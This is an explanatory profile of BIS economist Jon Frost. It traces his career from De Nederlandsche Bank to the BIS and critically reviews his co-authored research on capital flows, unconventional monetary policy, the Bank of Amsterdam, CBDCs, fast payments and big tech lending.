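# Jon Frost, economist at the Bank for International Settlements: career and publications

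## How did Jon Frost become a central bank economist?

Jon Frost is an American economist who heads the Innovation and the Digital Economy unit at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. The unit researches financial technology and is part of the bank's Monetary and Economic Department. Frost has published on capital flows, lending by technology companies, digital money and inequality, nearly always with co-authors. According to his BIS profile page, *Jon Frost*, he is also a research affiliate of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a centre at Cambridge Judge Business School that collects data on new forms of finance.

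Central banks own the BIS and use it as a bank, a meeting place and a research centre. It also hosts the secretariat of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates financial regulation for the G20 group of large economies. Before he came to Basel, Frost worked at De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank of the Netherlands.

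"Fintech" means new technology in finance, such as online lending platforms and payment apps. "Big tech" means large companies whose main business is digital services, such as e-commerce or messaging, some of which now also offer payments and loans. The BIS publishes research as BIS Working Papers and short policy notes as BIS Bulletins. Both series present the authors' views, not necessarily those of the BIS. DNB attaches the same disclaimer to its working papers, so Frost's findings are not official positions of either institution.

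### From Munich to Basel

Frost holds an MA in economics from the University of Munich. Before he joined DNB, he worked in the private sector in Germany and taught at VU University in Amsterdam, according to his biography at VoxEU, a site where economists publish policy columns. The oldest paper listed on his EconPapers page, titled *Details about Jon Frost*, is a 2008 study of what qualifications are worth to young people in informal jobs in Egyptian cities. In 2010 he contributed to a European Central Bank (ECB) paper on financial stability in countries that had applied to join the EU, and all his listed papers from the rest of that decade concern finance or monetary policy.

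He was at DNB by May 2013, when his name appeared on one of its working papers. By September 2014 he was affiliated with both its Financial Stability Division and its Economic Policy and Research Division.

DNB then seconded him to the FSB secretariat. According to *Jon Frost*, an undated VoxChina biography from those years, he coordinated the FSB's monitoring of fintech and contributed to its assessments of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system. He also supported several FSB committees and groups, including the Financial Innovation Network and the FinTech Issues Group. His work included analyses of fintech credit (loans arranged through online platforms outside ordinary banks) and of artificial intelligence in financial services, the subject of a 2017 FSB report. VoxEU also lists work on crypto-assets and on the software that firms use to comply with financial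 rules and supervisors use to check compliance.

His research seems to have turned to fintech with the FSB post. EconPapers lists no fintech titles by him before 2018, but almost all his titles from 2019 on are about fintech. He was also on secondment from DNB when he first came to the BIS, and by June 2020 his papers listed a BIS address.

### The Groningen thesis

Frost earned his doctorate partway through this career, defending his thesis at the University of Groningen on 15 October 2015 while publishing at DNB. The thesis is listed in the university's thesis list for *2014-2015* as *Capital flows, bazookas and unconventional monetary policy: Essays in international financial stability* (typing error corrected).

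RePEc Genealogy, a volunteer-edited register of who supervised whom in economics, lists Jakob de Haan and Steven Brakman as Frost's advisers. Brakman is professor of international economics at Groningen. De Haan, professor of political economy there, also worked at DNB and wrote a paper with Frost in 2013. Frost thanked both men in working papers from 2014 and 2015.

Frost's DNB working papers from 2013 to 2015 cover each subject in the title. They show what he was working on, but not which papers, if any, became chapters. They also share a methodological problem. Authorities usually intervene when trouble has already started or is on its way, so a naive comparison will tend to find bad outcomes wherever they acted. The quality of these studies depends mostly on how they deal with this problem.

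### Unconventional monetary policy

When a central bank has cut its short-term interest rate about as far as it can, it may turn to other tools, such as buying bonds or lending to banks for unusually long periods. In *Unconventional monetary policy of the ECB during the financial crisis* (2013), Pattipeilohy, van den End and colleagues, including Frost and de Haan, examined how much the ECB had used such tools and whether they had worked.

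They built three indicators from the balance sheets of eleven central banks. The ECB's balance sheet had grown sharply, but its composition had changed only moderately compared with the balance sheets of the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. To measure the effects of the ECB's interventions, they used market data, including bond yields, stock indices, exchange rates and the price of insurance against default, and calculated the yields that governments would have paid without the interventions. The ECB's long-term loans to banks generally lowered government bond yields in the short run. The Securities Markets Programme, under which the ECB bought bonds in troubled markets, had a visible effect only in summer 2011, when the ECB reactivated it for Italy and Spain, and that effect faded within a few weeks.

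These estimates depend on how accurate the hypothetical yields are. If the prices of stocks or default insurance also responded to the ECB's bond purchases, a benchmark that takes those prices as given will miss part of the effect. The result is decent evidence that the purchases had no large and lasting effect, but weaker evidence of the effect's exact size.

Frost also studied who gains from such policies. In 2014, he and Ayako Saiki, then a colleague at DNB, published *Does unconventional monetary policy affect inequality? Evidence from Japan* in the journal *Applied Economics*. Bond purchases can push up share prices, which helps households that own shares, but they can also support employment, which helps households that live on wages, so their overall effect on inequality is unclear from theory alone. Japan is a natural case to study because its central bank adopted these tools years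 before its peers, but causes are hard to establish there because the Bank of Japan eased when the economy was weak, and a weak economy itself shifts incomes. The article became one of the most cited of his DNB years, with 112 citations on EconPapers. Frost returned to the Japanese case in a 2018 working paper and a 2020 article.

### A theory of bazookas

The word "bazooka" in the thesis title comes from Hank Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary, who in July 2008 asked Congress for authority to inject capital into the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He argued that if investors know you have a bazooka in your pocket, you probably won't have to fire it. The government took control of both companies less than two months later, but the metaphor remained in use. In *A theory of bazookas*, Frost (2015) asked when a promise of support can be so powerful that nobody needs the support.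 He wrote the paper alone, in a project that DNB lists as begun in 2013.

The model has a public creditor (a government, say, or a central bank), a distressed borrower, and private investors who lend to both. The borrower's equity, meaning the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, changes from one period to the next like this (in slightly simplified notation):

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + r_f A_{t-1} - r_S S_{t-1} - r_{B,t-1} D_{t-1} + M_t$$

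Assets $A$ earn the risk-free rate $r_f$. The borrower pays $r_S$ on official support $S$ and $r_B$ on its private debt $D$. $M$ is the improvement from policy measures such as budget cuts, which carry a political cost that rises with the square of their size. The borrower defaults if equity turns negative.

The key variable in the model is $r_B$. Investors add a premium to the risk-free rate to cover the chance of default. The higher rate reduces the borrower's equity, which raises the premium again. For example, a borrower with debts of 100 and equity of 3 loses a third of its equity in a single period for each percentage point that investors add. A creditor can reverse this spiral by credibly announcing a maximum amount of support, its "firepower". Investors then see a better chance of repayment and charge less, so the borrower may stay solvent without drawing any money.

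Frost derived the conditions under which this works. The borrower must be solvent or close to it. The firepower must be large compared with what the borrower might need, but small compared with the creditor's balance sheet. The terms should improve the borrower's solvency, and strict terms also make it less keen to ask for the money. Ireland's government, for example, was too small a creditor. It rescued the country's banks in September 2008 and in December 2010 had to turn to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and European institutions for an €86 billion programme of its own.

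He then reviewed the crisis support programmes, including the US Troubled Asset Relief Program, bank rescues in Germany and Ireland, and the European rescue funds. Only the ECB's Outright Monetary Transactions met his strict definition of a bazooka. Under this programme, announced in 2012, the ECB offered to buy the short-term bonds of governments that requested European assistance and accepted its conditions. Frost attributed the programme's success to its unlimited size, the strength of the ECB's balance sheet and the link to policy conditions.

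That reading is plausible, but the cases cannot confirm it, because the model came after the events and the only success had all of the favourable features at once. The comparison therefore cannot show whether unlimited size would have been enough without the conditions, or the conditions without unlimited size. Frost also assumed that investors keep lending to a solvent borrower and only charge more. In the rival approach, known as global games, each investor also worries about what the others will do, and may refuse to lend for that reason alone. Anyone who thinks crises are mostly runs of that kind will find his account of panic incomplete.

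### Capital flows and the rules against them

Frost has worked longest on the remaining topic in his thesis title, capital flows. Frost and van Tilburg (2014), in *Financial globalization or great financial expansion?*, set out two explanations for banking crises. In one, large inflows of foreign money make countries vulnerable. In the other, domestic credit to firms and households grows too large. Private credit in advanced economies rose from an average of 93% of GDP in 1975 to nearly 180% in 2008, and their gross foreign investment positions quadrupled between 1988 and 2006, from about 50% to over 200% of GDP.

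The two economists used quarterly data on 43 countries from 1975 to 2011. They measured gross flows, which count what foreigners bring in separately from what residents send out. Net flows can hide the danger, because a country looks balanced if its banks borrow heavily abroad while its residents invest just as much abroad. In their regressions, gross inflows came before credit growth and before credit rose above its long-term trend. Both gross inflows and high domestic credit came before banking crises. The results supported both explanations, with foreign money mattering particularly in emerging economies.

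The study shows only the order of events, so it does not establish that foreign lending caused the boom. A boom may itself attract foreign lenders, and low interest rates worldwide could contribute to both. The study is better read as a search for warning signs than as an estimate of what would happen if a government refused foreign loans.

Frost next studied what governments can do about such booms. Macroprudential policies are rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole, such as limits on mortgage size or on foreign-currency borrowing. They often apply only to banks, so a household that cannot get a large enough mortgage from its bank may get one from an insurer or a finance company. Frost examined this shift with Janko Cizel, Aerdt Houben and Peter Wierts in *Effective Macroprudential Policy*, a 2016 IMF working paper that the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* published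 in 2019. Its subtitle refers to "cross-sector substitution", and Frost's VoxEU column compares it to a waterbed, where pressing down on one side raises the other. The comparison implies that the rules cause the shift, which is harder to show than the shift itself. If regulators tighten when demand for credit is strong everywhere, that demand, rather than the new rule, may be why non-bank lending grows.

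Frost, Ito and van Stralen (2020) addressed that problem in *The effectiveness of macroprudential policies and capital controls against volatile capital inflows*. Hiro Ito, of Portland State University, had been a visiting scholar at DNB in 2015, and René van Stralen worked in Frost's old division there. The three compared macroprudential rules with capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders, in 83 countries from 2000 to 2017. They also separated rules aimed at foreign currency, such as limits on foreign-currency loans, from other macroprudential rules.

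A simple regression would be misleading here, because countries restrict inflows when inflows are already strong. It could make a useful rule look useless or even harmful. The three economists therefore used a method from medical research called propensity score matching. They first estimated the probability that country $i$ would act in year $t$, given its circumstances the year before:

$$p_{i,t} = \Pr(\text{action}_{i,t} = 1 \mid x_{i,t-1}) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta x_{i,t-1})$$

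$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and $x$ is a set of conditions. The candidates included economic growth, credit growth, the soundness of the banks, and recent crises. They then matched each country that acted with one that had a similar probability of acting but did not. Suppose two countries each had an estimated 30% chance of limiting foreign-currency lending, and only one did so. The difference in their later outcomes, averaged over all such pairs, is the estimated effect of the rule.

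Capital inflows were lower in the year a country activated a foreign-currency rule and in the following year. The share of portfolio investment (foreign purchases of stocks and bonds) fell, while the share of foreign direct investment, which tends to be steadier, did not change significantly. Changes in capital controls had no significant effect on the volume or composition of inflows. Both kinds of macroprudential rules were associated with a lower probability of inflow surges and banking crises over the next three years.

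These results are stronger evidence of causation than those of the 2014 study, since matching removes the most obvious source of bias. But matching can only balance the conditions that the economists measured. A government with a capable supervisor may both adopt a foreign-currency rule and examine its banks more closely, and the estimated effect of the rule would then include the effect of the closer examination. The crisis results seem the most exposed to this problem, because good supervision affects crises directly. Frost and colleagues conceded that countries differ too much to control for every difference, and presented their results as statistical regularities.

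The study found no significant effect from capital controls, but it used annual data, which could easily miss a control that held money back for only a few months. The more favourable result also has a limitation. Frost and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ahnert and others, who found that when foreign-currency rules reduced borrowing by banks, firms made up part of the difference by issuing more foreign-currency debt themselves. A fall in bank borrowing can therefore overstate how much foreign-currency risk a country has shed.

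## What has he done at the Bank for International Settlements?

Frost has held four posts at the BIS. He started in the Innovation and the Digital Economy unit (IDE) as a Senior Economist and became a Principal Economist there. He then moved to Mexico City as Head of Economics for the Americas, and later returned to run IDE. His BIS profile doesn't date these posts, so the dates have to come from his papers and talks.

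### From Basel to Mexico City and back

Frost seems to have moved to Mexico City around the start of 2023. *The Bank of Amsterdam and the limits of fiat money*, a DNB working paper by Bolt, Frost and colleagues dated 18 January 2023, still gives his address as Basel. The BIS lists its own version, dated a day later, under its Americas office, and an undated copy gives his address as Mexico City. He was Head of Economics for the Americas by July 2024, when he spoke under that title at an IMF regional conference.

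His return is harder to date. A BIS podcast of 3 December 2024 still described him as working in the Americas office, and by August 2026 his BIS author page listed him as head of IDE. His EconPapers profile, last updated in December 2025, lists the Americas office, but economists maintain those profiles themselves and may be slow to update them. The World Bank's blog site still lists him as Head of Economics for the Americas, and an undated Building Bridges speaker profile still lists him as a Senior Economist.

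The Americas office is the BIS's link to the region's central banks. Frost led a team of economists and analysts there that did policy research and supported cooperation among central banks on macroeconomic policy, financial stability and digital innovation. He also helped write a chapter on the history of the region's central banks, *Lessons from 20 years of central banking in the Americas* (Tombini, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023). The chapter describes the office's work as policy dialogue, research, banking services and the activities of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks.

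Frost has been affiliated with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and has served on the board of FinTech@CSAIL, a financial technology initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

His work on the Americas often dealt with public finances. Tombini and colleagues argued that Latin American central banks could bring inflation down only temporarily while their governments' finances remained unsustainable. In his 2024 conference talk, *Fiscal and monetary policy uncertainty in the Americas*, Frost warned about governments that ran expansionary budgets while central banks kept policy tight. He argued that high uncertainty could make both kinds of policy less effective and add to inflation. His main paper on money also concerns a central bank, in eighteenth-century Amsterdam, that depended on a government with weak finances.

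### The Bank of Amsterdam

Frost, Wilko Bolt and Peter Wierts of DNB, and Hyun Song Shin of the BIS studied how negative a central bank's equity can become before people abandon its fiat money, which the bank does not promise to exchange for gold, silver or anything else. A central bank with negative equity owes more than it owns, but it can still do its job, as those of Chile, Czechia, Israel and Mexico have for a time. The paper, a study of the Bank of Amsterdam, appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. It grew out of a 2020 working paper by Frost, Shin and Wierts, *An early stablecoin?*, which treated the bank as a forerunner of stablecoins, private crypto-assets that aim to hold a stable value against ordinary money or other assets.

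The city of Amsterdam founded the bank in 1609, when merchants had to deal with many kinds of coin, some of them debased with cheap metal. Merchants deposited coins and received a balance, which they could transfer to each other for free or withdraw for a small fee. In 1683 the bank stopped redeeming balances in coin, and its guilder became fiat money. After that, people who deposited coins got a receipt as well as a balance. The receipt let them buy the same coins back after a fixed period, typically six months, for a fee of 0.25% on silver and 0.5% on gold.

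Bank guilders normally traded a little above coins, because they gave merchants access to the payment system for international trade. The bank tried to keep this premium, the "agio", between 4% and 5%. When the agio rose too high, the bank created guilders and bought coins with them. When it fell too low, the bank sold coins and cancelled the guilders it received. Modern central banks buy and sell bonds in much the same way.

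The bank's main borrower was the Dutch East India Company. After war with England broke out in 1780, the company's sales of trade goods in the Netherlands fell from 20.9 million guilders to 5.9 million within a year. The bank responded by lending it more, and its loans to the company rose from nothing in June 1779 to 7.8 million guilders in February 1783. Meanwhile, receipt holders took out their coins, and the bank sold another 3.5 million guilders' worth of coins to support the agio. By the summer of 1783, coins backed only 28% of the bank's money, down from 97% four years earlier.

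The city had regularly collected the bank's profits but lacked the tax revenue to cover its losses. It eventually issued bonds for 6 million guilders to recapitalise the bank, but soon diverted the money to other uses. After French armies invaded in 1795, the new authorities published the bank's accounts, and its guilder fell to a discount of nearly 30% against coins. King William I founded DNB in 1814, and the old bank closed in 1820.

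### How the model finds the break point

Bolt and colleagues based a model on this history, in which each merchant chooses between bank money and coins. Bank money is more useful when trade is brisk and when many other merchants hold it, so each merchant has to guess what the others will do. If they all knew the exact state of the economy, there could be two stable outcomes, with either everybody or nobody holding bank money, and the model could not predict which would occur.

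The four economists solved this problem with a global game, the approach Frost had not used in his theory of bazookas. Each merchant $i$ knows only his own benefit from bank money, $v_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the state of the economy and $\varepsilon_i$ is a small personal difference. Merchants whose benefit exceeds a cut-off $v^*$ hold bank money, and the others hold coins. If the personal differences are small enough, only one cut-off is possible.

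The bank has to match its supply of money to this demand, and its balance sheet limits what it can do:

$$C + L = M + E$$

$C$ stands for the coins the bank can sell, $L$ for loans it cannot sell, $M$ for bank money and $E$ for equity. When demand falls, the bank sells coins to reduce $M$, but it runs out of coins when $M$ reaches $L - E$. Suppose all merchants hold bank money, so that $M$ is 1, and the bank has coins of 0.5, loans of 0.5 and no equity. It can keep the agio on target until half of the merchants leave. If it had paid out coins of 0.1 to the city, its equity would be −0.1 and it could keep the agio on target only until 40% of them left.

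The break point is the state of the economy at which demand has fallen to this floor:

$$\theta^* = v^* + \frac{\Phi^{-1}(L-E)}{\sqrt{\beta}}$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $\beta$ is larger when merchants' circumstances are more alike. More loans or lower equity raise $\theta^*$, so the bank needs a stronger economy to keep its money on target. Bolt and colleagues also found that the collapse becomes abrupt as uncertainty about the economy and the differences between merchants both shrink towards zero. Above the break point all merchants hold bank money, and below it none do and the money's price is zero.

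The model is a good explanation of why a central bank can always create money but may be unable to withdraw it, but it is less convincing on losses. Because the balance sheet must balance, $L - E$ always equals $M - C$, the amount of money not covered by coins. Writing off a bad loan lowers $L$ and $E$ equally, so the floor does not move. Negative equity therefore matters in the model only when it reflects a shortage of assets that the bank could sell.

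A related weakness of the abrupt collapse is that the merchants in the model never react to the bank's balance sheet. In that limiting case, the last term of the formula vanishes and the break point equals $v^*$, which does not depend on the bank's loans or equity. In Amsterdam, however, the publication of the accounts set off the steep fall of 1795. The real decline was also slower than a sudden jump to zero. The agio dropped to 2% in July 1789, turned negative in October 1790 and recovered briefly before the 1795 fall.

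### Lessons for central bank capital

Economists usually give three reasons why negative equity need not be a problem for a central bank. It can pay its debts with new money, it earns a profit from issuing money, and the government can recapitalise it. Bolt and colleagues pointed out that the first reason fails when the bank needs to reduce the money in circulation, for example to fight inflation. This mattered in January 2023, when central banks were raising interest rates and losing money by selling bonds they had bought in earlier crises. These losses fit the model better than bad loans do, because selling a bond that has fallen in price withdraws less money.

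The four economists concluded that central banks need sound finances and, above all, a government that can and will support them. They warned against proposals to cancel government debt held by central banks, which would impose large losses. But a modern central bank can also tighten policy without selling assets, by paying commercial banks more interest on their deposits, an option missing from the model. This also costs money, so government support still matters, but a shortage of saleable assets is less likely to force a sudden break.

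Bolt and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence of rapid flight from a currency comes mostly from developing economies with high inflation. They knew of no case in an advanced economy with an independent central bank and credible government support, and they did not estimate where the break point would lie today. Their work makes a good case for having government support available, but a central bank cannot use it to determine how much capital to hold.

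### Central bank digital currencies

Merchants in Amsterdam could switch from bank money to coins, and people today might switch to private digital money. Many central banks have responded by working on central bank digital currencies (CBDCs). A CBDC is a direct claim on the central bank, whereas an ordinary bank balance is a claim on a commercial bank. Retail CBDCs are for the general public, and wholesale CBDCs are for transactions between financial institutions.

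Frost and his BIS colleagues Raphael Auer and Giulio Cornelli tracked work on central bank digital currencies (CBDCs). In a December 2021 draft of *Rise of the central bank digital currencies*, they scored each country or currency area from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant the central bank had announced no work on a CBDC, 1 meant published research, 2 meant a pilot or practical test, and 3 meant a currency in large-scale use. They scored retail and wholesale projects separately and took the higher score as the overall index. In mid-July 2020, 55 of the 175 countries and currency areas scored above zero, 30 of them with retail projects, and none had reached 3.

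The three economists then used an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes, to look for factors associated with higher scores. Overall scores were higher in countries with more mobile phone use and greater capacity for innovation. A country with average values for all the variables had a 14% probability of being at the research stage and a 9% probability of running a pilot. With mobile phone use one standard deviation higher, the probabilities were 19% and 17%. Wholesale projects were further along in countries with more developed financial systems.

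Retail projects were further along where the informal economy was larger. Auer and colleagues suggested that authorities there may want a data trail for transactions. However, the simple correlation between the overall index and informality is negative. Countries with large informal economies tend to have fewer mobile phones and less innovation, and the positive link appears only after the regression accounts for such differences, so it depends on whether the three economists controlled for the right variables.

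They also compared the designs of retail projects. As of October 2021, most central banks that had chosen a design wanted the public to hold a direct claim on the central bank while private firms dealt with customers. Only two were considering a system run entirely by the central bank, and more than 30 had not yet specified a design. None of the projects was meant to replace cash.

The draft's abstract referred to "drivers" of CBDC projects, but the abstract of the final version in the *International Journal of Central Banking* (2023) refers to factors that "correlate" with them. The more cautious wording is better, since the regressions compare countries at a single point in time and cannot show what made a central bank act. The index counts only work that central banks have made public, so a secretive central bank may look inactive. Its more lasting value is probably as a record, which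 Auer and colleagues kept updating after publication. Their March 2024 update includes live retail currencies.

### Fast payments

Many countries already have another public option for digital payments, a fast payment system, which moves money between accounts within seconds at any hour, usually from one ordinary bank balance to another. Brazil's central bank runs one called Pix, which costs merchants 0.22% of a transaction on average, against 1.1% for debit cards and 2.2% for credit cards. More than 100 countries and territories have such systems, but few people use them in some of those places.

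In *Fast payments* (2024), an article in the *BIS Quarterly Review*, Frost and several colleagues studied which features are associated with heavier use of fast payments. Their sample contained 1,030 monthly observations from 13 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Mexico, Sweden and Thailand, between April 2001 and December 2023. The outcome was the month-to-month change in the number of fast payments per person. The regression controlled for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year, such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

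Letting payment companies other than banks take part had the strongest link with use, and was associated with a 3.5% increase in transactions per person. Each additional type of use, such as paying bills or shops, was associated with a 2% increase, as was each additional connection to a foreign system. Public ownership was associated with a 1.8% increase. How banks settled the payments among themselves made no significant difference. People made an average of five payments a month, so even the largest of these effects is less than a fifth of a payment per person. But the outcome is a monthly change, so an effect of that size could add up if it recurred each month.

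Some of the link between adoption and a system's uses and foreign connections may arise because operators have more reason to add features to a system that is already popular. The ownership result looks the weakest. A regression that allows for permanent differences between countries provides little information about the effect of ownership unless ownership changes during the sample, and *Fast payments* does not mention it among the features that changed. Frost and his colleagues also lacked data on whether banks had to join. Brazil requires large banks to take part in Pix, so some of the apparent benefit of public ownership could come from compulsory membership.

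A separate box in the article covers access to finance. *Fast payment systems and financial inclusion* (Aurazo and Franco, 2024) used survey data from 148 countries and found more borrowing from financial institutions in countries with a fast payment system. It found no significant link with account ownership or the use of digital payments after allowing for country and time differences. This is a little surprising, because one would expect a payment system to affect payments first. Aurazo and Franco called their evidence only suggestive.

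Frost continued this work in Mexico City. In December 2024 the BIS published *Faster digital payments*, a volume on experiences in the Americas and elsewhere. He contributed to its overview, *A revolution in digital payments*, and to chapters on Costa Rica and India. He also worked with World Bank economists on whether CBDCs and fast payment systems compete with or complement each other. The question matters for a central bank with a limited budget, because a successful fast payment system already offers much of the convenience that a retail CBDC is meant to offer.

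### Tokenisation and stablecoins

In April 2025 Frost discussed tokenisation with Erin English of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Tokenisation means recording claims such as deposits or bonds as digital tokens on a programmable platform, which could let a buyer's payment and a seller's bond change hands in a single step. In November 2025 he and Morten Bech explained in a BIS podcast how tokenisation could improve the international financial system. His 2025 publications include a BIS Bulletin on tokenised government bonds, another on anti-money-laundering compliance for crypto-assets, and a working paper, *Competing digital monies*.

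In 2020, he and Auer wrote about stablecoin regulation with the legal scholar Douglas Arner. His 2025 Bulletin *Elasticity in the monetary system* is easiest to understand through the Amsterdam research. Bolt and colleagues called the early Amsterdam guilder a "rigid" stablecoin because the bank issued money only against coins that customers deposited. The later guilder was "elastic" because the bank could create more when trade needed it. In normal times, the bank used this freedom to make seasonal loans to the East India Company, and these loans kept payments flowing. A stablecoin issuer that holds full reserves cannot lend in this way, nor can it make the kind of loans that ruined the bank. The case for elastic money therefore depends heavily on who supervises the lending and who covers the losses.

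*Quantum Bayesian Inference* (2026), which Frost wrote with Carlos Madeira, Yash Rastogi and Harald Uhlig, is far removed from his work on payments. It presents a proof-of-concept quantum algorithm for Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities using new data.

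## What did he and his co-authors find about technology companies as lenders?

Frost has also worked on big tech credit, meaning loans from companies such as online marketplaces. In *BigTech and the changing structure of financial intermediation* (2019), Frost, Gambacorta and colleagues asked where this lending had grown and whether these companies judge borrowers better than an ordinary credit score does. The working paper has 160 citations on EconPapers, more than anything else on Frost's page there.

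Frost was at the FSB at the time. His co-authors at the BIS were Hyun Song Shin, its Economic Adviser and Head of Research, and Leonardo Gambacorta, who was head of IDE by 2021. The others were Yi Huang of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Pablo Zbinden of Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace whose loans the paper examines.

Frost went on to write regularly with these co-authors. The economics index IDEAS lists 20 works by him with Gambacorta and 10 with Shin, including five with both, counting different versions of a paper once. He has written with Gambacorta mostly about digital lending, crypto and payments. His work with Shin is more often about money itself, including CBDCs and the Bank of Amsterdam. Giulio Cornelli is a co-author of 18 works, many of which use new datasets and one of which is about artificial intelligence and inequality.

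### Why a marketplace might know its borrowers

When a small shop applies for a loan, a bank usually wants audited accounts and relies on a loan officer's judgement. Many small firms in poorer countries don't have audited accounts. In a 2016 survey by Mercado Libre, 70% of its merchants wanted a loan to invest in their business, but only 25% had access to bank loans.

The marketplace already records each merchant's sales, prices, customer reviews, complaints and delivery times. CGAP's *Those star ratings do matter for financial inclusion* charts a relationship between Mercado Libre's seller ratings and credit ratings. Payment records also show who trades with whom, so a cluster of accounts with few links to other businesses may point to a fraudulent application. According to Frost and colleagues, many such lenders say they review more than 1,000 data points per borrower.

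A technology company can also generate data on borrowers who lack it. MYbank, the online bank of the Chinese payments company Ant Financial, wanted to lend to small farmers who did not sell online, but their bank records were poor and open to manipulation. Ant gave the farmers QR code posters that let customers pay through its Alipay app at no cost to the farmer. MYbank could then use these payments to calculate the farmers' credit scores.

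Technology companies may also find it easier to collect debts. Mercado Libre's merchants receive their money through its payment service, Mercado Pago, so the company can take late repayments from that account. A merchant who defaults may also lose access to the marketplace. *Big Tech, Financial Intermediation and the Macroeconomy* (De Fiore, Cornelli and colleagues, 2024) models this threat of exclusion as the reason borrowers repay. Low default rates are therefore hard to interpret, because they may come from good judgement of borrowers or from the lender's hold over people who need its platform. Alessandra Bonfiglioli of Queen Mary University of London raised this point in a discussion printed with the 2019 article. The article acknowledges the lender's advantage in enforcing repayment but does not separate the two effects.

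### Where big tech credit grew

Frost and colleagues compared 64 countries in 2017. They took data on fintech credit from the CCAF and collected the big tech figures from annual reports, public statements and contacts at the companies. Some figures were rough. The ride-hailing company Grab, for example, published only a total for Southeast Asia, so the economists divided it among Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore by GDP.

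Their first regression estimated the probability that country $i$ had any big tech credit:

$$BT_i = \alpha + \beta_1 y_i + \beta_2 y_i^2 + \gamma LI_i + \delta RS_i + \mu BN_i + \rho X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$BT$ is 1 if big tech credit exists and 0 otherwise. $y$ is GDP per capita, $LI$ is the Lerner index (a measure of how far banks' prices exceed their costs), $RS$ is the strictness of bank regulation, $BN$ is the number of bank branches per 100,000 adults, and $X$ is a set of controls such as mobile phone use.

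The estimate for $\gamma$ was 0.883, so a country whose Lerner index was one standard deviation (0.131) higher was about 12 percentage points more likely to have big tech credit. A country with one standard deviation fewer bank branches was more likely to have it by about the same amount. Richer countries were also more likely to have it, though the effect weakened as income rose. These results fit the idea that technology companies enter where banks are expensive or scarce. But the estimates depend on very few countries with big tech credit, 17 according to the article's text and 15 implied by its statistics.

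Frost and his co-authors found no significant link between the strictness of bank regulation and either the presence or the amount of big tech credit, although they write in the article's summary that big tech firms lend more where regulation is less strict. They did find this link for total fintech credit, which includes big tech credit. Regulation one standard deviation looser went with roughly twice as much fintech credit per person, and the link was stronger in countries where big techs lent. They took this as evidence against the view that online lenders thrive by escaping strict bank rules, since lending should then have been higher where rules were stricter. However, their index of regulation covers rules for banks and does not directly measure laws that keep technology companies out of banking.

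Alexander Popov of the ECB, the other discussant, noted that a single year of data could hardly support causal conclusions, a limitation acknowledged in the article. He suggested following countries over time. Gambacorta replied that big tech lending had become large enough to matter for whole economies only in 2017 and had started at about the same time everywhere, so such tests would have to wait a few years.

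### Mercado Libre's scores against the credit bureau's

For the second question, the economists used Mercado Libre's loans to small businesses in Argentina from January to December 2017. The company sorted borrowers into five groups, from A (safest) to E. The local credit bureau's scores gave three groups. The loss rate is the value of loans at least 30 days late, as a percentage of the amount lent:

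| Credit bureau's rating | A | B | C | D | E | All | Share of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Medium risk | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 45 |
| High risk | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 30 |
| All | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 100 |

Of every 1,000 pesos that Mercado Libre lent to borrowers the bureau considered low-risk, 7 were late. Of these borrowers, those the company rated A had practically nothing late, while those it rated E were late on 84 pesos per 1,000. A lender with only the bureau's rating would have treated both groups alike.

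The company's rating distinguished much less between borrowers whom the bureau considered high-risk. Their loss rates ranged only from 2.2% to 4.0%, and groups B, C and D all had the same rate. These borrowers matter most for the claim that big techs can serve people whom banks turn away, because Argentine banks would generally have refused them. Frost and colleagues pointed out that these borrowers' overall loss rate of 2.8% was similar to that of premium small-business customers at traditional banks. But that rate covers only the high-risk applicants whom Mercado Libre accepted. The bureau's score might look better if the test included everyone who applied.

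The economists also formally compared the scores on 7,300 observations using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect forecast 100%. The bureau's score alone reached 64%. Adding facts such as recent sales and client reviews raised this to 68%, and Mercado Libre's machine learning score reached 76%. The 95% confidence intervals of the last two did not overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

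The gap could still come from better data or a better method, since the winning model had both. Bonfiglioli proposed running Mercado Libre's rating through the same simple regression as the bureau's score. The cause matters for competition because rivals can copy a method much more easily than years of private sales records.

Guido Ascari, another participant in the discussion, observed that the test left out what banks learn from long relationships with customers. The study compared Mercado Libre with a credit bureau, not a bank. Gambacorta answered that a direct comparison was difficult because big techs were entering markets that banks typically did not serve. A later Chinese study, *BigTech credit and monetary policy transmission* by Huang, Li and colleagues, did compare the two kinds of lender, though on a different question. It found that a big tech bank made smaller business loans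 than traditional banks and was more likely to lend to new borrowers when monetary policy eased.

The sample also ended before Argentina's currency crisis of 2018. Frost and colleagues wrote that only a full business and financial cycle could show whether the advantage would last. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because Mercado Libre kept the raw data confidential. Zbinden disclosed that he worked for the company and had investments in it. According to the article, neither Mercado Libre nor Ant Financial influenced its content.

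### Did the loans help the borrowers?

The third part of the April 2019 working paper was about whether firms grew after borrowing. In slides from September 2019, Frost and colleagues reported the results for Mercado Libre's merchants in Argentina. They compared merchants who used a credit line for the first time with merchants who had been offered one but had not used it, in a sample of 40,762 observations. The estimated differences in annual growth were 0.747 for sales and 0.793 for the number of products on offer. If these are ordinary growth rates, the gaps are 75 and 79 percentage points a year.

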